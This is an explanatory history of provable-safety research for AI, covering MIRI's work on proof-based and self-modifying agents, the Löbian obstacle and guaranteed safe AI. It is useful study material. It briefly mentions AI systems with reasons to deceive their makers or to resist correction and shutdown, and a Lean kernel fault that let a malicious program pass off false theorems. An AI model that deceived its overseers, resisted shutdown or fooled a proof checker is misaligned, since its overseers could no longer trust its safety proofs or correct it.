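# From proof-based agent theory to guaranteed-safe AI: the history of provable-safety programmes, 2001 to 2026

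## What it means to prove that an AI is safe

Provable-safety programmes aim to show by mathematical proof, and not by testing alone, that an AI system will stay within stated limits. Developers mostly test today's systems on many inputs and fix the bad behaviour they find, but this cannot show that no faults remain. A proof can cover every case at once, and engineers have long used proofs on software whose failure could kill people or lose large sums of money.

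Two bodies of research have applied mathematical proof to AI safety. The first developed in the 2000s and 2010s around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Its researchers studied idealised agents that reason by proof. The second began in December 2022, when the researcher David Dalrymple published a plan called Open Agency Architecture. It came to include a family of proposals known as guaranteed safe AI, and a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Whether the second grew out of the first depends partly on what each meant by a proof. A very small machine is enough to explain the terms.

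### A lift with six states

Consider a lift that serves two floors. Only the car's position (at the ground floor, at the upper floor or between them) and its door (open or shut) matter here, so the lift has six states. A small program, the controller, operates the door and the motor. It starts the motor only when the door is shut, and it opens the door only when the car is at a floor. Could a passenger ever face an open door between floors?

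To prove that a lift is safe, an engineer first writes down a model of its states and the moves between them. In this model, the lift starts at the ground floor with its door shut.

| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Ground floor, door shut | Door opens | Ground floor, door open |
| Ground floor, door shut | Motor starts | Between floors, door shut |
| Ground floor, door open | Door shuts | Ground floor, door shut |
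| Between floors, door shut | Car reaches ground floor | Ground floor, door shut |
| Between floors, door shut | Car reaches upper floor | Upper floor, door shut |
| Upper floor, door shut | Door opens | Upper floor, door open |
| Upper floor, door shut | Motor starts | Between floors, door shut |
| Upper floor, door open | Door shuts | Upper floor, door shut |

The engineer then needs a specification, a formal statement of what is acceptable. For the lift, it is "the car is never between floors with its door open". Computer scientists use the term "safety property" for a requirement that something bad never happens.

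A computer can start at the first state, follow every possible move, record each new state and stop when it finds no more. It finds five states. It never reaches the sixth, in which the door is open between floors, so the specification holds. This is model checking, which *Introduction to Model Checking* (Katoen, 2013) defines as an automated and systematic check of a formal property against a finite model. If a programmer left out the controller's first rule, the same search would find a two-move path to the bad state (the door opens, then the motor starts), and the tool would print that path as a counterexample.

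Five states can be checked by hand, but Katoen's lectures include a program barely larger than the lift that fools most readers. Three loops run side by side and share one number, x. One loop adds 1 whenever x is below 200, another subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0, and a third resets x to 0 whenever it equals 200. x can reach −1, although the program appears to keep it between 0 and 200. This happens if x is 200 and the third loop resets it to 0 just after the subtracting loop has checked that x is above 0 but before it subtracts. A tester might run the program for a long time without hitting that order of events, but an exhaustive search is bound to reach it. Researchers used the same method to find an error in the Needham–Schroeder encryption protocol that had gone unnoticed for 17 years.

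### From a search to a proof

The result about the lift can also be written as a proof. An ordinary mathematical proof leaves routine steps for the reader to fill in. In a formal proof, every step is written out and follows by a fixed rule from the axioms or from earlier steps, so a machine can check it. The proof for the lift uses the list of five states and three facts from the table: the starting state is on the list, every move from a state on the list ends in a state on the list, and no state on the list has an open door between floors. By induction on the number of moves, the lift never reaches the bad state, however long it runs.

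Someone who receives the list can confirm all this by looking up eight moves, without repeating the search or trusting whoever did it. Such a list is called a proof certificate, and a program that checks it is called a proof checker. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, the checker is a minimal kernel that only checks finished proofs. The software that searches for a proof can be complex, and its bugs won't cause an invalid proof to be accepted as long as the kernel is sound.

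The main attraction of this division of labour for AI is that a powerful system that nobody trusts could find the proofs. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is easy. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that a checker may need just a few hundred lines of human-written code, and that people would have to understand only those lines, not the proof or the AI. Checking is also easier than finding for machines with too many states to list. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA's current statement of its programme, gives the Lyapunov function as the standard example of a certificate. This function is a quantity that falls as a system runs, much as a pendulum loses energy to friction, and it shows that the system will settle down. It can be hard to find but is much easier to check.

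### The world model

The table of moves combines the controller's rules with a description of how the lift responds to commands. A description of how a system's actions change its surroundings, like this one of the lift, is called a world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues explain why proofs about AI need a world model. Without one, a proof can show only how a program's outputs depend on its inputs, for instance that a lift's controller sends no signal to the motor while the sensor reports an open door. Passengers care about what the lift does, and proving anything about that also requires a description of how the motor moves the car. The gap between output and outcome is much wider for a chatbot. Whether its advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the world model would have to describe a good part of human life.

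A world model need not be complete or certain. The table lists both floors the car might reach next, because the choice depends on the passenger, and the proof covers both. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to model human behaviour, which nobody can predict in detail. A model can also assign probabilities to its moves, or sets of probability distributions when no single distribution can be justified.

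In machine learning, "world model" has another meaning: a network's learned, predictive picture of its environment, which people may be unable to read. The two meanings may converge. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that both predict well and can be formally analysed. The history of provable safety is mostly about models that people can reason about mathematically, however those models were made.

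### What such a proof establishes

The theorem about the lift is conditional. It establishes that if the lift behaves as the table describes, its door is never open between floors. A worn latch that lets the door spring open in transit would endanger a passenger without contradicting the theorem, because the table doesn't include that move. If the move were added to the table, the proof would fail.

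Dalrymple and colleagues work out a simple case of how an imperfect model weakens a proof's guarantee. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. Then the specification holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. The logic stays sound throughout, but errors in the model can accumulate. If ε is one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability is about 90% over 1,000 moves of the lift and about 37% over 10,000.

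The specification can also be wrong. A controller that never moves the car satisfies the lift's specification, as does one that shuts the door on a passenger's arm. The developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Engineers can usually notice such an omission in a lift's specification and add the missing requirement. The problem is worse for a capable AI, because a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations may stop tracking it once a system with strong planning abilities optimises against the measure. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification for such a system may have to be highly accurate.

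The proof itself can be wrong. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) cites a digital signature scheme that its inventors published in 2007 with a four-page proof of security. The proof contained an error, and two years later other cryptographers broke the scheme. Machine checking removes most, but not all, of this risk. In July 2026, within an hour of a formal report, Lean's developers fixed a fault in its kernel that let a malicious program pass off any statement as a theorem. According to the developers' account, as excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the fault came to light through an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. For high-risk cases, among which it lists "unaligned AI", Lean's manual describes a stricter procedure that uses external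 checkers and a trusted copy of the theorem.

For working software, the record suggests that the assumptions are the weaker point. The seL4 proof, one of the most thorough in existence, shows that the kernel's machine code does what its specification requires and that no program can read or alter data without permission. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions. They include the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and some 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proof also assumes that the hardware works correctly, so it doesn't cover errors such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit of memory.

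AI agents wrote a file-compression program, lean-zip, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under a gigabyte. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which another AI agent ran the program on hostile input more than 105 million times. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it did find two bugs outside what had been proved. One was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on, and the other was in a part of lean-zip about which nobody had proved anything. Ammann expects the same at larger scale. As AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to trust, and therefore audit, only the specifications and the assumptions around them.

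### Agents that reason by proof

The lift controller follows two rules, and people use tools to prove things about it. Much of the early research at MIRI instead concerned agents that do the proving themselves. A proof-based agent is an idealised agent that takes an action only when it can prove a statement about that action's results.

The clearest example is FairBot, a program that Barasz, Christiano and colleagues analysed in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the paper, the players are programs that can read each other's source code. FairBot searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if a proof exists and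 defects otherwise. When two FairBots play each other, a result in logic called Löb's theorem guarantees that both find their proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's.

Barasz and colleagues also proved, from outside the program, that no opponent can defect against FairBot while it cooperates, as long as the axioms of arithmetic do not lead to falsehoods. Both uses of proof can therefore apply to one program, but they are still separate, and an agent that reasons by proof may behave badly. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent that has to choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. It looks for proofs of what each choice would yield, and takes the ten unless it can prove that the five is worth more. Given enough time, it proves that if it takes the ten, it will get nothing, so it takes the five. The logic is valid, and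 the statement it proved is true because the agent does not take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement whose first half is false counts as true.

An engineer checking a lift does not have this problem. The engineer can ask what would happen if the motor started with the door open, even though the controller never does that, because the physical lift has a definite response to the command. The agent with the two bills reasons about a world that includes its own choice, so supposing that it takes the option it rejects leads to a contradiction.

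The field of agent foundations grew out of puzzles like this one. Its researchers seek the mathematical principles of reasoning, choice and goal-pursuit for agents that are part of the world they act on. Most of the early work took place at MIRI.

Even proofs written by people outside the system can be about different things. MIRI's 2013 article suggested that when Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, wrote of provably friendly AI, he probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, not its behaviour in the physical world. Such proofs do not need a model of the AI's surroundings, whereas guaranteed safe AI does.

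### Four kinds of link

Two research programmes can both aim for proofs without one descending from the other. Computer scientists were proving programs correct long before anyone worried about superintelligent machines; Katoen traces this work back to Alan Turing in 1949. The recent proposals may also descend from control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines within bounds, and from applied category theory, which studies how complex systems are built from parts.

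A later programme could be the heir of an earlier one in four ways, and the history from 2001 to 2026 offers a test of each. The two may share reasons, if the later programme's founders want proofs because of the same argument about why advanced AI is dangerous. They may share mathematics, which is the easiest link to document because papers cite the theorems and definitions they use. They may share people, who are also easy to trace, though researchers who change employers often change their views. And they may share funding, which shows what a funder hoped for but not necessarily what the researchers took from one another.

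## 2001 to 2013: why proofs were wanted, and the obstacle they met

Early alignment researchers wanted proofs mainly because they expected AI systems to rewrite themselves. The mathematician I. J. Good had suggested in 1965 that machines would eventually be able to improve their own intelligence, and that each improvement would help them find more, soon putting them far ahead of people. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the Singularity Institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from this "intelligence explosion". As early as 2001, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the design features and cognitive architecture he thought a benevolent AI would need.

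A lift's controller does not change its own code, so a proof about that code continues to apply. If an AI edits its own code, a proof about the old code may not apply to the new. Yudkowsky often heard that this made safety impossible, since a powerful AI could delete any constraint its makers had put in. He replied in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) argues that being able to change one's goals is not a reason to change them. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not now want people to die. By the same reasoning, an AI with good goals would want to keep them, though it could still damage them by mistake.

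### Ten thousand rewrites

Suppose each rewrite independently has a one in 10,000 chance of corrupting the AI's goals. The risk builds up as it did with the imperfect model of the lift, so the chance that the goals survive 10,000 rewrites is again about 37%. After 100,000 rewrites it is less than one in 20,000. For a 99% chance of surviving a billion rewrites, a number MIRI's researchers liked to consider, the risk per rewrite would have to be about one in 100 billion. Testing for a risk that low is impractical, because 95% confidence that the risk was no higher would require about 300 billion trials without a failure.

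Yudkowsky's model for doing better was computer chip design. A chip with 155 million transistors has to be right when it leaves the factory, because nobody can issue a patch afterwards. Engineers therefore prove parts of the design correct. Automatic provers of the time could not do this alone, since the number of possible proofs grows too fast to search, and people cannot be relied on to check billions of steps. So a human chose each intermediate result, a complex program found a formal proof of it, and a simple program checked every step. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI modifying its own code might have both the inventiveness to design large changes and the rigour to verify them.

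The comparison depends on a property of formal proof that Yudkowsky had explained on a mailing list in 2005, in a message that MIRI later quoted. A proof is not certain, because the axioms might contradict each other. But if they do not, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, since the extra steps bring no independent sources of failure. The same holds for a series of rewrites that an AI proves safe from the same axioms. The designers take one large gamble on the axioms and the specification at the start, and the risk does not build up with every rewrite. (Hardware faults, which the seL4 proof also leaves out, are an exception.)

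The 37% figure assumes that failures are independent and equally likely at each rewrite, and neither need be true. If the risk began at one in 100 and fell tenfold with each rewrite, the total risk would stay below 1.2%, however many rewrites followed. An AI that became a better programmer with each version might achieve something like that, and it might also repair its predecessors' bugs. But it could not be expected to repair every kind of bug, because if the part that judges rewrites were faulty, the AI would be using that part to decide what counts as a fault. The arithmetic therefore does not show that an AI without proofs is doomed, but anyone who expects such an AI to stay safe needs to explain why the risk would fall fast enough. Proof offered one such explanation, and mathematicians could start work on it straight away.

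Yudkowsky also had to explain how anyone could prove things about a mind. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for predicting what an arbitrary program will do, even whether it multiplies two numbers correctly. Engineers can still build chips that multiply because they choose designs they understand. Likewise, a civil engineer needs to design one bridge that will carry 30 tons, not determine whether any possible structure would. By this reasoning, people must design an AI to be provable from the start and can't assemble it from parts that happen to work and verify it later.

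### What MIRI expected of a proof

MIRI's staff did not expect certainty from proofs. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, made the point in October 2013 in the article on mathematical proofs from which the 2005 message comes. His main examples are from cryptography, where "provably secure" had become a selling point. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system could also factor a certain large number. The theorem guarantees security only if factoring is hard, which Rabin assumed. Soon afterwards Ron Rivest pointed out that an attacker who tricked the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice could break the system much more easily. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked an early version of the RSA system by studying the error messages it returned after failed attempts. Other attackers measure a computer's power consumption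 or the radiation it gives off. None of these attacks contradicts a theorem, because each used a route that the formal requirements had left out.

Muehlhauser expected the same trouble to be worse with AI, because specifying "friendliness" involves a lot of philosophy, which people are notoriously bad at. Proof helps mostly with what Yudkowsky's chapter calls technical failure, where an AI doesn't work as its makers think it does, rather than philosophical failure, where they succeed in building the wrong thing.

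MIRI's slogan was "If we prove it correct, it might work", and without a proof it definitely won't. The second claim goes far beyond the cryptographic examples. Most software that people rely on has not been proved correct, and much of it works. MIRI treated AI differently because it thought a self-improving AI would be "world-critical", so people might not survive to correct a mistake. That is a good reason to want a proof, but it does not show that every unproved design must fail.

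MIRI also did not assume that anyone would verify a whole artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with broad abilities like a person's. In a footnote to his article, Muehlhauser suggests that early AGIs might be built in layers, with only the top layer, which controls the rest, designed for formal proof. He also reports that staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because so many people took it as a promise of perfect safety. Yudkowsky had been less careful in old remarks, several of which a reader found and Muehlhauser added to the article a year later. In one, from December 2008, Yudkowsky describes programmers creating a mind that could modify itself with "deterministic precision", and calls this the only way he could see to hit a narrow enough target.

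Muehlhauser also interviewed researchers in formal verification and computer security for MIRI in 2013 and 2014. One of them, Roger Schell, a security specialist, described cases in which long-term research had paid off and suggested reasons why such work is still uncommon. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, a MIRI essay, cites that interview and gives the example of covert channels, hidden routes by which a program can leak information, for instance through the timing of its actions. Researchers studied them successfully decades before anyone saw one in actual use. The essay uses such cases to argue that research on AGI safety could start early, but grants that nobody knew whether it would be as productive. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher outside MIRI, was more definite. *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), on his website Self-Aware Systems, calls proof the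 best current technique for guaranteeing safety.

All of this assumed that somebody would design an AGI to be understood, and MIRI had doubts about that as well. Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records an October discussion in which a participant explaining MIRI's choices said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". The participant added that such a system would have a very different architecture from one designed for safety from the ground up. So MIRI took up the mathematics of self-modification while at least some of its people thought the first AGI would probably not be the kind of program the mathematics described.

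### An agent that builds its successor

The chip comparison assumed that a reasoner can use proofs to check its own replacement. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked whether this is possible even in principle. They did the original research themselves and refined it at MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013, the first with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano, who also worked on FairBot. In the paper, agents "tile", like identical tiles repeating across a floor, if each one will approve building another very similar agent with the same goals.

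The agent in the paper, A, is a proof-based agent with a goal G and a formal system T. T contains at least the usual axioms of arithmetic, which are enough to describe programs and proofs. A takes an action *b* only if it finds a proof in T of the statement "if I do *b*, then G". G might be that no disaster ever happens in a small simulated world.

Now let A consider building a successor, B, that uses the same rule, the same goal and the same T. B is supposed to be an improvement. It may think faster, or it may see things that A has not yet seen. In either case A cannot work out in advance exactly what B will do. If it could, it would already be as capable as B, and there would be little point in building it. A can only reason about B in general terms:

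1. A reads B's source code and sees that B will take an action *b* only if T proves "if B does *b*, then G".
2. So A can prove in T that, whatever B does, there will be a proof in T that the action leads to G.
3. A wants to conclude that, whatever B does, G will in fact hold. Only then does the acceptance rule allow it to build B.

A has to make the step from "there is a proof that this action is safe" to "this action is safe" inside T, even though the step seems obvious. For that, T must prove a statement of the form "if T proves φ, then φ", which logicians write as □φ → φ, with the box standing for "T proves". Since A doesn't know which action B will choose, it needs the statement for every action that B might take.

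A does not need this kind of trust when B shows it a finished proof that a particular action is safe, because A can check the proof line by line and accept the result. The problem arises when A must approve proofs before anyone has written them.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem, which lets two FairBots cooperate, also stops A. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if a system like T proves □φ → φ for some statement φ, then it also proves φ. T can therefore prove that its own proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can already prove the statement.

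The argument relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Kurt Gödel's method for writing such sentences in arithmetic gives a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves L, then φ". Suppose T proves □φ → φ.

1. Imagine that T proves L. Then T proves what L amounts to, namely "if T proves L, then φ".
2. T can also check its own finished proofs, so it proves that it proves L. Putting this together with step 1, T proves φ.
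3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if T proves L, then T proves φ. The reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside T, so T proves □L → □φ.
4. By assumption T also proves □φ → φ. So T proves □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is just what L amounts to. So T proves L.
6. T can check that proof as well, so it proves □L. With step 4, it proves φ.

The argument is so damaging because it works for any φ. If the designers try to give T full self-trust by adding □φ → φ as an axiom for every φ, then T proves everything, including that 0 equals 1. It also proves that any given action leads to G, so an agent that was supposed to act only on proof has a proof in favour of every action it considers.

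If the designers leave the axioms out, A is safe but cannot build B, at least by this route. This is the Löbian obstacle, and it stops A from approving a successor exactly like itself. That is more serious than some safe rewrites happening to have no proof, since an AI could reject those and adopt others. The problem is arguably worse still, because an agent that keeps running tomorrow is also a kind of successor, and A has no general proof that its own later decisions will be sound.

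Agent A could hold the belief "T is sound" outside T, as an assumption about how its logic relates to the world, much as people trust their own reasoning without proving it sound. Löb's theorem would not apply, but A could still trust only reasoners weaker than itself. A would act on T together with the belief that T is sound, which lets it trust a successor that relies on T alone. A successor that also acted on the outside belief would rely on more than T. A's belief does not cover that extra assumption, so A could not trust a successor that reasons as it does.

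### The ladder, and ways around it

Let T<sub>0</sub> be ordinary arithmetic, and let T<sub>1</sub> be T<sub>0</sub> plus an axiom, for each statement φ, that if T<sub>0</sub> proves φ then φ is true. T<sub>2</sub> extends T<sub>1</sub> with the same kind of axioms about T<sub>1</sub>'s proofs, and so on. None of these systems has such axioms about its own proofs, so Löb's theorem does not make them inconsistent. An agent that uses T<sub>3</sub> can build one that uses T<sub>2</sub>, which can build one that uses T<sub>1</sub>, which can build one that uses T<sub>0</sub>. The last agent cannot approve a successor by this method.

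Each successor thus has a weaker logic than its maker, although the purpose was to let an AI improve itself. Logicians do number systems beyond all the finite ones, but the ladder still runs out if the AI starts there, because any descending sequence of such numbers ends after finitely many steps. In practice the ladder might be long enough, since a short program can define rung 10<sup>100</sup>, which would allow more rewrites than any AI could ever make. MIRI was more interested in the theory. An agent that is right to trust its own reasoning ought to be able to trust an identical agent, and a countdown fixed by its designers does not explain how.

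Researchers at MIRI found ways to avoid running out of systems, each with a drawback. One is to use an endless sequence in which each system T<sub>*n*</sub> can prove that whatever T<sub>*n*+1</sub> proves is true. In its simplest form this again leads to a contradiction, which can be prevented by using a fact that holds for every number but that the systems cannot prove in general. An example is that no number encodes a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory (assuming that those axioms are in fact consistent). T<sub>*n*</sub> then proves only that T<sub>*n*+1</sub>'s theorems are true if *n* does not encode such a contradiction. A program can check this condition for any particular *n*, and it always holds, so each agent can build the next. None of the systems can prove that the process continues forever, and this is enough to block the contradiction.

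These systems all prove something false. Löb's theorem still applies to the sequence of systems as a whole, and the only way to satisfy it is for every T<sub>*n*</sub> to prove that some number encodes a contradiction. Each agent therefore believes that the sequence has a last system, even though it can check that any given system is not the last.

With a bottomless ladder, the agents can safely rely on their proofs that something bad never happens, but not on their proofs that something good eventually will. Suppose the goal is for nothing bad ever to happen in a simulated world that T can follow step by step. If the agent proves this, it is true, because if a disaster did happen at some step, T would prove that too by calculation and contradict itself. Now suppose the goal is to press a button on some day or other. Today's agent knows that tomorrow's will act only on a proof that somebody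 presses the button. It trusts that proof, so it concludes that the button will get pressed and leaves the job for tomorrow. Tomorrow's agent reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. MIRI's researchers called this the procrastination paradox. A commenter on *Tiling Agents*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, cites it when asking under what conditions an agent's proof that it will reach a goal means that it does.

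Another repair, which MIRI called parametric polymorphism, keeps one system for every agent in the line. In a simple version, this system, T, has an extra symbol, κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. T also has a new axiom for each statement: if κ is above 0 and T proves the statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1. These axioms don't lead to a contradiction. If κ is 0, they add nothing, and T is as sound as ordinary arithmetic. If κ is 1, they add only that whatever T proves about κ is true when κ is 0, which the first case has already established. The same argument then works for each larger number in turn.

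The agent's goal then has to take the form "no disaster for the next κ steps". Suppose A takes one step and hands over to B, which acts only if it can prove that there will be no disaster for κ steps after the handover. A cannot assume that whatever B proves is true, but the axiom allows it to conclude that there will be no disaster for κ − 1 steps after the handover. A has checked its own step, which brings the total to κ, so it can approve B. B can approve an identical C in the same way. An observer outside the system can see that the argument works for any κ and conclude that the line of agents stays safe for ever, but the agents themselves cannot draw that conclusion. They also cannot use the method directly for a goal with no time limit, such as pressing the button eventually, unless someone sets a deadline.

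Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say their technical methods show that the obstacle can be avoided, but only partly solve the underlying puzzles about rational agents. They extend their agents to worlds the agents only partly know, and give what they call a very crude extension to probabilities. The limited treatment of probability is a serious gap for any practical use. Almost nothing an AI does in the real world comes with a proof that it will succeed, so an AI that needed such a proof before acting would do almost nothing.

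Probability may also weaken the obstacle itself. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that it doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though he did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, meaning that they choose the action with the best average outcome by their own values. Twelve years after the Löbian obstacle was named, researchers were still working out when an agent should trust its successor, but they no longer required a proof before the agent could act.

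### Reflection in a working proof assistant

Most of the research on self-trust was not implemented in software. An exception was *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), in which Benja Fallenstein of MIRI and Ramana Kumar of the University of Cambridge's Computer Laboratory made a version of "if φ is provable, then φ" work in HOL4. HOL4 is a proof assistant, like Lean, and is based on higher-order logic (HOL), which engineers had long used to verify hardware and software.

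HOL cannot prove that all its own theorems are true, for the reasons Löb gave. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore worked with two copies. The outer HOL is the one the user works in. Inside it they defined an inner HOL, whose formulas and proofs are objects that the outer HOL can prove things about. They then added to the outer HOL the assumption that there is a "large cardinal", an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove that one exists. With such a set, the outer HOL can construct a model of the inner HOL, a mathematical universe in which the inner HOL's statements are true or false.

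The reflection principle takes a few more steps. If the inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in the model, because the inner HOL's rules of proof are sound. Before the user can conclude φ, the outer HOL must also establish that φ means the same thing in the model as it does outside. Much of the work went into this step, because users of HOL define their own functions and types as they go. The software has to replay those definitions in the inner copy and produce a theorem connecting each inner term to its outer counterpart. "Proof-producing" in the title means that the software generates an ordinary proof each time, with the large cardinal as an explicit assumption, and HOL4's kernel checks it like any other. The kernel therefore doesn't need reflection as a new rule.

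This is one rung of the ladder, since HOL with a large cardinal can prove that HOL without one is sound. To go further, Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and implemented model polymorphism, a relative of the method with κ in which the model of the inner HOL can change with a number. Putting the theory into software did not make the obstacle any smaller, but it made the assumptions needed to get round it easy to see, since they all appear in the theorem.

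According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein undertook the exercise because she thought that people who worked only on the mathematical theory might misjudge where the engineering difficulties would lie. She turned out to be right, since the most important difficulty came from HOL's type polymorphism, which had played no part in the theory of self-trust. (Type polymorphism is unrelated to the two MIRI techniques with similar names.) It lets one theorem about lists cover lists of numbers, words or anything else, and an embedding of one HOL in another has to cope with all those types.

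The collaboration is also early evidence of a direct link between alignment research and formal verification. MIRI contributed an unusual question and borrowed existing tools and methods, those of HOL4, to study it. Kumar worked on the foundations of such tools. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues give a machine-checked account of what HOL's statements mean and a proof that the rules of a related proof assistant, HOL Light, are sound. They also produced a verified implementation of its kernel. That work was worth doing regardless of any argument about superintelligence, because a fault in a proof assistant's kernel matters to anyone who relies on its proofs.

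The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit then starting to fund AI safety research, paid for more of this work. The project's public code, *hol-reflection*, lists a grant from the institute's 2015 programme. Fallenstein and Kumar planned to use the money to build toy agents inside HOL, a system in which a computer could check every step of the agents' reasoning about their successors.

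## 2014 to 2020: the case for highly reliable agent designs and how funders judged it

Self-trust was one of several problems on MIRI's research list by the time Fallenstein and Kumar had reflection working in HOL4. Fallenstein had drawn up the list in 2014 with Nate Soares, who soon became the institute's executive director. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe six problems that they thought researchers could start on before anyone knew how to build a superintelligent machine. They grouped four of them under "highly reliable agent designs", the search for a kind of agent that reasons well and behaves as intended even in situations its programmers never imagined. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call this one of the most controversial and ambitious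 approaches to AI safety.

### Why testing would not be enough

In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, which was set to design an oscillator. It produced a circuit that used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A search on a simulated board that included only the features that seemed relevant would not have found this trick, so testing in the simulation would have given no warning of it.

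Soares and Fallenstein expected far stranger surprises from a machine that plans better than people do. Such a machine could behave well in every test and then find options in the world that the testers had not thought of, with catastrophic results. They wanted extensive testing and a gut feeling that the system would keep behaving well, but also a formal understanding of why it should.

Designers with that understanding would know exactly what problem their system has to solve and why the system should solve it. Explaining why a particular system should work has to wait until somebody has one, but work on specifying the problem can start at any time. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last,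 whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle, by exploring the tree of all possible moves and replies and working backwards from the final positions. The full tree is far too big to search, so practical programs take shortcuts through it, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to explain why any shortcut should work.

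They admit that people have often built things first and explained them later, but argue that some of the theory has to come first where mistakes can cost lives. The strength of this argument depends on what early failures would look like. Engineers can find the theory they need as they go along if the first badly designed systems fail in small and visible ways, but not if the first serious failure is irrecoverable.

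Soares and Fallenstein also restricted the list to problems that nobody else was likely to solve and that people could not safely hand to a future AI. An AI with poor vision could still do good research on computer vision, but nobody should rely on an AI with reasons to deceive its makers to work out how to remove those reasons. Soares and Fallenstein thought program verification was "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable software, but they left it off MIRI's list because an active research community was already working on it. Guaranteed safe AI would later draw heavily on that field.

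### The six problems

- Realistic world models: how can an agent learn about a world that it is part of, and find in it the things its goals refer to, such as diamonds?
- Decision theory: how should an agent work out what would happen if it took an action that it will not in fact take?
- Logical uncertainty: how should an agent assign probabilities to claims that it could settle by calculation if it had enough time?
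- Self-trust, or "Vingean reflection": how can an agent rely on a successor that is smarter than itself and whose actions it cannot predict?
- Corrigibility: how can designers build an agent that has no incentive to resist when they correct it or switch it off?
- Value specification: how can an agent learn what people want when they cannot write it down?

The first four are the highly reliable agent designs. FairBot belongs under decision theory, and the Löbian obstacle under self-trust.

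MIRI's best-known result of the period came from its work on logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein explain the problem with a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone who does not know which machine is in the box is uncertain in the ordinary way. But someone with the full blueprint may also not know where the ball will come out, because the machine is too complicated to follow. Standard probability theory cannot represent this second kind of uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows. An AI that has to predict what a long program will do faces the same problem as the person with the blueprint.

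### Clearing up confusion, or certifying a system

Accounts of this research often conflate the claim that theory would clear up people's confusion about what good reasoning is with the claim that a finished AI should carry a proof that it is safe. Someone can believe the first without the second. Shannon's game tree, for example, helped people understand chess programs, but it did not prove that any practical program would win.

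MIRI's texts from these years make the first claim. Soares and Fallenstein write that a general theory of reliable decisions would help people design and evaluate safe shortcuts, even if nobody could build the ideal agent it describes. They come closest to the second claim when they discuss AIs that modify themselves. They suggest that before making a dangerous modification, an AI may need something like the formal methods engineers use for autopilot software, though it would reason mostly with probabilities.

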